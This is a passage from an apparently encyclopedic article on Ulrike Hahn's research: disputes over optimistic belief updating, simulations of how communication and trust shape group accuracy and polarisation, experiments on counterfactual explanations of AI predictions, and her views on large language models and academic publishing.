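*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016), on which Hahn was senior author, used simulations to argue that this method is unsuitable too. The team also ran five experiments and found no evidence of bias.

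An invented example shows two of the difficulties. Ann thinks that 40 per cent of people like her will be robbed, but she puts her own risk at 20 per cent because she lives in a quiet street. She then learns that the true average is 30 per cent. This is good news, and if her reasons for feeling safer still hold, Bayes' rule implies that she should lower her estimate of her own risk to about 14 per cent. An experimenter who compares the 30 per cent average with her original 20 per cent estimate will classify the news as bad and score her as moving 6 points in the wrong direction.

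Better sorting solves only part of the problem. Ben has equally good reasons for feeling safe, but he guessed an average of 20 per cent and put his own risk at about 9 per cent. When he too learns that the average is 30 per cent, he should also end up at 14. Ann and Ben were both wrong about the average by 10 points and both follow Bayes' rule, but Ann lowers her estimate by 6 points after good news, while Ben raises his by only 5 after bad news.

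Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered both points. Two earlier studies had also asked people for their estimates of the average, and the asymmetry remained after correct sorting. The second artefact arises only among people whose evidence about themselves points mostly in one direction. Shah and colleagues had given 93 per cent of their simulated people evidence that they were safer than average, with a mean likelihood ratio of 0.70, where 1 means no difference from the average person. Garrett and Sharot's real participants had a mean of 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and at 1 the artefact disappears.

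They also criticised the experiments on positive events, in which people had seemed pessimistic. Shah and colleagues had made up the statistics for these events, and most of the figures were low. If the figure is low, a person whose estimate starts above it has more room to move towards it than one whose estimate starts below it. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guess at random and then move a random distance towards the figure. With the skewed figures, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed false optimism about negative events and false pessimism about positive ones. With figures centred on the middle of the scale, only 5 per cent showed a difference. In a new study with centred figures, real people were optimistic about both kinds of event.

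This is a strong reply to those particular experiments. It also supports Shah and colleagues' general point, since simulated people without any bias looked optimistic.

In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) then used events that people neither want nor fear. In three pre-registered studies with 300 participants in all, people still seemed to update their beliefs asymmetrically. A wish for good news can't explain that, so Burton and colleagues attributed the apparent asymmetry to the method. The results also varied between samples and statistical techniques in ways that the researchers could not interpret.

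*There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) re-analysed Burton and colleagues' data. Burton and colleagues had left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined analysis. With it included, three of the four supplementary analyses narrowly missed significance. The main analysis had not allowed the asymmetry to vary from person to person, which makes false positives more likely. The true figures again averaged about 30 on a scale from 0 to 100.

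Garrett and Sharot also ran their own study with 100 people, using centred figures and events such as buying laundry detergent, and their main analyses found no asymmetry. But of three further analyses of the same data, two found significantly more updating upwards and one found significantly more downwards. This looks a lot like the variability that Burton and colleagues had complained about.

The basic pattern does replicate. In Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people again responded more to good news than to bad news about negative events, while the results for positive events were inconclusive. Punit Shah, who had led the 2016 critique, was a co-author. Researchers still dispute how much of the pattern comes from people's wishes and how much from the task.

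### Why talking can make a group less accurate

Hahn's main collaborators in her research on groups come from Lund and Munich, where she held visiting posts. Erik Olsson, in Lund, developed the simulation model she uses most. Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow, both at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy in 2018, worked with her on how simulated people judge their sources and how this affects a group.

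A small example shows why good individuals may not make a good group. Three people guess the length of a bridge that is 100 metres long. They say 70, 90 and 140, which average exactly 100. After talking, they say 85, 90 and 95. Two guesses are now much better and none is worse, but the average is 10 metres too low. The original errors cancelled out because two guesses were too low and one was too high. The conversation removed that diversity, leaving all three guesses too low.

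Similarly, when 101 voters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to 60 per cent if they all copy one voter. The prize-winning paper *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes, 2018) used simulations to study this kind of loss in accuracy.

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson tested groups of real people in *The kind of group you want to belong to* (2015) and found that a group's structure, meaning who talks to whom, affected its accuracy.

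Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, compared a wide range of structures by simulation. Their agents start undecided about a claim, consult outside information, exchange opinions, and trust one another to varying degrees. Two features of a network accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how well groups found the truth. One was connectivity, the average number of contacts per agent, and the other was clustering, the extent to which an agent's contacts also know each other. Groups with more of either did worse, and were more likely to get stuck, wholly or partly, on a false opinion. (The 96 per cent describes differences between networks. It doesn't mean that the groups were right 96 per cent of the time.)

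The main cause of such failures is double-counting. Suppose a source that is right 66 per cent of the time supports a claim, which raises a listener's belief in it from 50 to 66 per cent. Three friends who heard the same source then repeat the claim. If the listener treats all four reports as independent, belief rises to 93 per cent, although there is only one piece of evidence. The listener may then confidently repeat the claim to the same friends. Angere and Olsson's *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* draws the lesson that scientists should publish later and less often.

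### Trust and polarisation

Listeners who don't know a source's record can also judge how far to trust it by how plausible its claim is. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a good source, right 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. The stranger asserts something that the listener thinks only 10 per cent likely. By Bayes' rule, belief in the claim should rise to about 21 per cent, but the chance that the stranger is a good source should fall from 50 to about 26 per cent. A listener who already thought the claim 90 per cent likely should instead raise that chance to about 62 per cent, so the two listeners now disagree about the stranger as well as the claim.

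Some philosophers have recommended this strategy as rational, and experiments by Peter Collins, Hahn and others indicate that people use it. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, studied what happens when a whole network uses it. They compared agents who revise their trust in this way with agents who always assume a source is right 66 per cent of the time.

Their networks had 30, 60 or 90 agents in a "small world", where agents have few contacts, those contacts tend to know each other, and short chains still connect everyone. Each agent began with a belief of 0.5 in a single claim. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10 per cent chance of receiving evidence directly from the world, which was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time. An agent whose belief passed 0.8 had a 25 per cent chance of telling others. The researchers ran each condition 100 times.

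They also gave every agent a "shadow", a copy that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated. Any difference between an agent and its shadow must therefore come from communication.

They measured accuracy by the squared distance between belief and truth, so a belief of 0.8 in a true claim has an error of 0.04. Better evidence reduced error in every condition. Trust strategy made surprisingly little difference, and network size also had little effect. Communication reduced error when the evidence from the world was good and increased it when that evidence was poor. Agents became more accurate when they received more evidence from the world and communicated less, and under those conditions communication helped in networks of all sizes.

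The results for polarisation were more worrying. Hahn and colleagues called a group polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that it was false. Shadow agents with fixed trust never polarised. Communication and revising trust each produced some polarisation on its own. Together they could have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the effect grew with the size of the network.

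These agents divide into opposed camps even though they have no feelings, party loyalties or wish to avoid opposing views. Polarisation alone therefore does not prove motivated reasoning. Some agents became certain of a falsehood because they happened to receive misleading evidence.

The conclusion about size is less secure, because a larger group is more likely to contain one extremist of each kind even if talking has no effect. Hahn and colleagues replied that polarisation did not increase with size among the shadows with fixed trust. But those shadows never polarised, so they are a weak test of this worry. A second measure, the widest gap between neighbouring beliefs in the group, gave the same overall pattern.

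### From simulated networks to real ones

A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient for an effect and isolate that cause in a way that no study of Facebook could, but not how common the cause is in real life. The 2024 networks had at most 100 agents and one claim to settle, so applying the results to social media with billions of users is a large extrapolation. Hahn and colleagues accept that researchers still have to check such effects in real networks.

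The results also depend on how the agents in the model communicate. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Leon Assaad, a philosopher in Munich, compared three forms of communication under identical conditions. Ten agents each collected 100 pieces of evidence and then passed on the evidence, averaged their beliefs, or merely stated whether they thought the claim was true. Passing on evidence helped unbiased agents most, since an agent with four contacts then has 500 pieces of evidence instead of 100. Averaging beliefs also helped. Stating opinions, which is how Hahn and Olsson's agents communicate, generally made groups less accurate than not communicating. Their warning is therefore mainly about opinions shared without the reasons for them.

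Research with other models also gives no support for a general rule that less communication is better. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution, while poorly connected groups did better when members copied the most successful person. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the philosopher Kevin Zollman's earlier result favouring sparse networks did not hold when they changed his model's settings.

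One remedy is to let simulated people exchange arguments. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) introduced NormAN, a model that does this. Its Bayesian network defines both the true state of the world and the evidence that agents can find and pass on. Hahn, Assaad and Burton used NormAN in 2024 to compare exchanging arguments with averaging beliefs. The model connects Hahn's work on groups with her earlier theory of argument strength.

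In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), Burton, Nicole Cruz and Hahn re-examined the evidence that moral language helps messages to spread. A correlation between moral wording and sharing doesn't establish that the wording caused the sharing, since a message's topic or its sender's number of followers could also explain it.

Hahn's fellowship group in the Netherlands in 2022–23 planned to connect the two kinds of research. According to NetIAS, the group wanted to find algorithms that can mediate a discussion when people can't meet, and to build realistic models of how such algorithms change opinions. Hahn herself would first identify the "signature effects" that make a model's assumptions recognisable in real behaviour, and then develop experiments to test whether the algorithms improve actual deliberation.

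Birkbeck also lists her project "Crowd Prediction with Algorithmically Moderated Social Networks". Judging by its title, it applies the same idea to forecasting, with an algorithm managing how the forecasters communicate. Forecasts are a convenient test for such a system because researchers can eventually check them against what happened, whereas many political discussions never produce an answer to check the group against.

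## Research and public statements on AI

Hahn's work on AI consists of experiments with Marko Tešić, an article she signed with 27 other researchers, and comments in her own name. The article and most of the comments are about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. The first experiments examined how people interpret explanations of predictions made by a simpler kind of system, which predicts a fact about a person.

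### Explanations that mislead

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down Tom's loan application. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the system would have offered Tom the loan if his salary had been at least £30,000. Such explanations are attractive because they seem to show people what to do next, but they can mislead because most AI systems learn only correlations in their data. For example, a system can use the fact that someone rents a penthouse to predict a high salary, because people who rent penthouses tend to earn a lot, but renting one would not raise Tom's salary.

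Tešić and Hahn (2022) had reason to expect confusion, because people often judge causes by imagining alternatives. Their paper, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, gave the example of a runner who loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blame the painkiller if she could have taken one without that side effect, but less so if the alternative would have made her just as tired.

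In their first experiment, 93 people had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including education, hours of sleep, an office plant and a penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that the friend earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant.

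Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to their friend to raise his salary. The recommendation measured causal belief, since someone who advises buying a plant to raise a salary presumably thinks that plants raise salaries.

People who received explanations gave significantly higher recommendations than either of the other groups, but their expectations were not significantly higher than those of people who heard only the prediction. So the explanations apparently changed people's views about what would raise a salary, but not about what is associated with a high one. Education and sector of employment were exceptions, probably because people already believed that these affect pay. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, and Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment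 too small to measure it well.

They therefore repeated it with 271 people and gave half of them a correction. For those who received explanations, the correction said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations also describe only correlations. Explanations again raised recommendations among people who got no correction, but the correction significantly lowered the recommendations of people who had received explanations, to about the level of those given only the prediction.

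That result is useful to anyone who designs such systems, but the note was hard to miss because participants saw it on its own page and again before they answered the questions. Small print at the bottom of a bank's letter might have much less effect. The explanations were also invented, and few real systems would reverse a salary prediction because of an office plant alone. Tešić and Hahn expected the effect to be at least as large in fields that people know less about, but they tested only salaries.

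### How far to trust the explainer

Listeners also learn something about a person from the explanations that person gives. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments on this, in which the explainers were people, not AI systems. The experiments brought Hahn's earlier work on source reliability into research on explanation.

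In an experiment with 52 people and five scenarios, adding an explanation to a claim raised average confidence in the claim from 51 to about 62 per cent, and the speaker's perceived reliability from 45 to about 58 per cent. In one scenario, Dave tells Jimmy that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Some participants read only this claim, while others also read Dave's explanation that people stayed at home and that those with money fled to the country. People might have copied one rating into the other, so a further experiment asked each participant for only one rating, and both effects remained.

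The last and largest experiment had 959 participants and varied the speaker's expertise. In the Black Death scenario, for example, Dave was either a high school student or a senior researcher in global health. These were the average ratings of confidence in the claim, in per cent:

| Speaker | Claim alone | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Expert | 64.8 | 70.0 |

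Giving an explanation made speakers more convincing, and the effect was about twice as large for non-experts as for experts. A non-expert who gave an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert who did not. This makes sense if listeners take a good explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, because they already assume that an expert does.

Many participants were confident about the vaccine claim without any explanation because it agreed with what they already knew. The study used only good explanations, and Tešić and Hahn thought a poor one might reduce confidence. They mentioned machines as possible explainers, but it would take a separate experiment to test whether a good explanation makes an AI system seem more reliable in the same way.

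### The article on collective intelligence

Jason Burton, another of Hahn's former doctoral students, led the article with 28 authors, *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). It considers how LLMs affect the ability of groups to solve problems that individuals can't. The article gives expert opinion as of 2024, and because it has so many authors, readers can't tell from it which parts Hahn cared about most.

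They expected LLMs to help mainly by making participation easier. LLMs can translate and help people write, so more people can join a discussion. LLMs can also speed up the search for ideas, summarise different opinions and help a group find a consensus.

One risk is that people who get their answers from an LLM may stop contributing to shared resources such as Wikipedia, according to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*. LLMs learn from what is online, where minority views may be rare, so their answers can suggest more agreement than there is. They may also repeat false information found there. Burton and his co-authors called on developers to disclose their training data sources and accept external audits and monitoring.

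Researchers have since tested whether LLMs can help groups decide. They used a "hidden profile" task, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know individually. Suppose the three members of a hiring committee all know three good things about Anna and one about Maria, and each also knows another good thing about Maria that the others don't. If they discuss only what they all know, Anna wins three to one. If they share everything, Maria wins four to three.

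In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups with a total of 1,475 members a task of this kind, in which they had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had an LLM facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some received a single message asking them to share information, and some had no help. The LLM got the least active members to take part more, and groups shared more information. But neither the LLM nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final decisions.

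*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reported a more favourable result from a hiring task given to 138 groups of three. The LLM, which had no information about which candidate was best, sent messages either to the whole group or to each member privately. With an LLM, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without one. Messages to the whole group led people to disclose more about the best candidate, while private messages led them to repeat less of what everyone already knew.

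An LLM can help a group make a better decision, but more discussion alone is not enough. The experiments differed in group size and task, and either difference could explain why decisions improved only in the later one. Human facilitators also failed to improve decisions in the 2025 experiment, which suggests that the task was hard rather than that the LLM was an unusually poor facilitator. The 2026 result fits Assaad's finding that simulated groups gain from exchanging evidence.

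The evidence on diversity supports the article's warning, but diversity also depends on how LLMs are used. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 99 people produced more varied ideas than 99 separate sessions with an LLM. When the researchers gave each session a different invented persona, the LLM's ideas became about as varied as the people's. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which 625 humans or LLM agents chose and rewrote stories from their neighbours in a network. Mixed groups were more diverse than groups of only humans or only LLMs.

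*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the article's concern, which is fair coverage of minority views rather than variety in ideas and stories. It compared LLMs' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia and found that the claims matched what is written in English better than what is written in the local language.

### Do LLMs merely repeat published experiments?

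In November 2024 the Centre for Cognition, Computation and Modelling began a series of online seminars called "The Cognitive Science of Generative AI". The Centre acknowledged concerns about the risks of AI, including its environmental impact, but limited the series to scientific questions: what we can learn about human cognition from generative AI models, how the models differ from it, and how cognitive science can help us understand them.

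The opening speaker was Eric Schulz of Helmholtz Munich, whose laboratory gives LLMs the behavioural tasks that psychologists give to people. He also presented Centaur, an LLM that his group had fine-tuned (trained further) to predict what people do in more than 160 experiments.

Hahn (2024), in *We had our first talk in the seminar series*, was surprised that such models predict people so well, because choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards is not a linguistic task, even if the experimenter describes it in words. She did not conclude that the models think like people. She thinks computer models of the mind, including her own, mainly show how much information the data contain. If the best psychological theory predicts 60 per cent of people's choices and an LLM predicts 70 per cent, the theory misses some regularity in people's behaviour, even if nobody knows how the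 LLM found it.

Another user asked whether the models had seen these tasks in their training data. Hahn replied that a published paper usually gives only a summary, for example that people who faced 60 pairs of gambles chose the less risky one 80 per cent of the time. The model has to choose between the two options in each of the 60 pairs, and nothing in the questions labels either option as risky. To match people, it would have to identify the less risky option and choose it about as often as they do. She contrasted this with tests of whether someone understands another person's false belief, where papers print both the question and the right answer.

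A statistician disagreed, pointing out that textbooks and lecture notes, including his own, print complete examples of such gambles along with the option most people preferred. If the figures in a new question were close enough to those in the examples, a model could treat them like words and reproduce the usual choice. He and Hahn also disagreed about whether this would count as generalisation. He thought the output could be little more than training data with some noise added, and objected to any wording that implied abstract reasoning.

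His explanation is plausible for famous gambles that appear in every course, but less so for a large and varied set of experiments, most of whose items probably never appear in a textbook. Hahn's point that the human choices were never in the training data can hold only for models without Centaur's fine-tuning, which used records of what people chose. A fair test of a model fine-tuned this way would use gambles whose figures are unlike any in print.

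### Rationality as an empirical question

In April 2023, Hahn published a blog post titled *"Stochastic parrot" is a misleading metaphor for LLMs*. Critics often use the phrase to dismiss LLMs as systems that string words together by probability without any grasp of their meaning.

She took a more general position in June 2026, in her entry on rationality for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. She wrote that whether an AI system deserves credit for reasoning or making decisions is largely a conceptual issue, but that whether its behaviour conforms to the norms of rationality is a "wholly empirical question". Researchers can check whether its answers contradict each other, whether the options it proposes have the highest expected utility, and how it plays against others in the games economists study.

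For example, a model might rate "it will rain and be windy tomorrow" as more probable than "it will rain tomorrow". That breaks a rule of probability, whether or not one calls the model's process "reasoning". Hahn also rejected the idea that machines are rational by definition because they lack emotions, since research on people does not show a strict opposition between emotion and rationality.

In *Human Rationality* (2025), a review for the 2026 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Hahn argues that even purely descriptive research depends on norms. The review is about people, but this argument also applies to machines.

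Her division works well for beliefs but is harder to apply to preferences, because expected utility depends on how much someone values each outcome. Before researchers can say that an LLM chose badly between two gambles, they have to answer the conceptual question of whether it has values of its own or should act on its user's.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) provide the kind of evidence that Hahn asked for. They tested several families of LLMs with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. In tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave the rational answer. Instructing the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

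"Are LLMs rational?" therefore has no single answer, even for one model. The results also revive the dispute about training data. Textbooks often give and explain the correct answers to tasks about beliefs, so a model might do well on these tasks because it has learned from those explanations. By Hahn's distinction, success on them is weaker evidence of a general ability than success on questions whose answers nobody has published. Doing well on the textbook tasks still counts as rational behaviour on those tasks, which is all that her empirical question is about.

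### Universities and publishing

Hahn has publicly criticized AI's effects on academic life. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn (2026) described how arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, had rejected her paper on what might be going wrong in the debate about reasoning in LLMs. arXiv said the paper did not contain enough original or substantive research. She objected that other researchers are supposed to judge that, and that papers are posted early so that they can do so openly and quickly.

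She returned to the subject in *AI is not inevitable*, an online discussion in early 2026. She argued that several groups with different motives are damaging scientific publishing. Some people submit fraudulent papers or act maliciously, while honest scientists use AI to produce more work and remain in charge of it. She saw no solution, but thought that finding one would require working out how these groups' actions combine.

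Her other example was teaching. Many students use AI tools even where universities forbid them. One participant described asking an AI system for an answer and then checking it. Hahn replied that a degree is supposed to teach people *how* to check, and that students who rely on AI for answers don't learn to do so. When the same participant suggested treating AI systems as students who have to pass the course, Hahn said that she had no wish to make them better, that they were already doing great damage, and that she would rather "put a brake on that".

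But Hahn also thought that critics are wrong to call LLMs random text generators, because meaningless text would not have caused these problems. She thought that persuading people to use AI less requires understanding what they get from it. Another participant accused her of blaming students for something that companies were promoting with hundreds of billions of dollars. Hahn answered that she was describing a well-documented problem, and that she had put "organic" in quotation marks when writing about how people adopt these tools precisely because of that promotion.

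Hahn has no traceable public statement in her own name on AI safety research, alignment or specific regulation.
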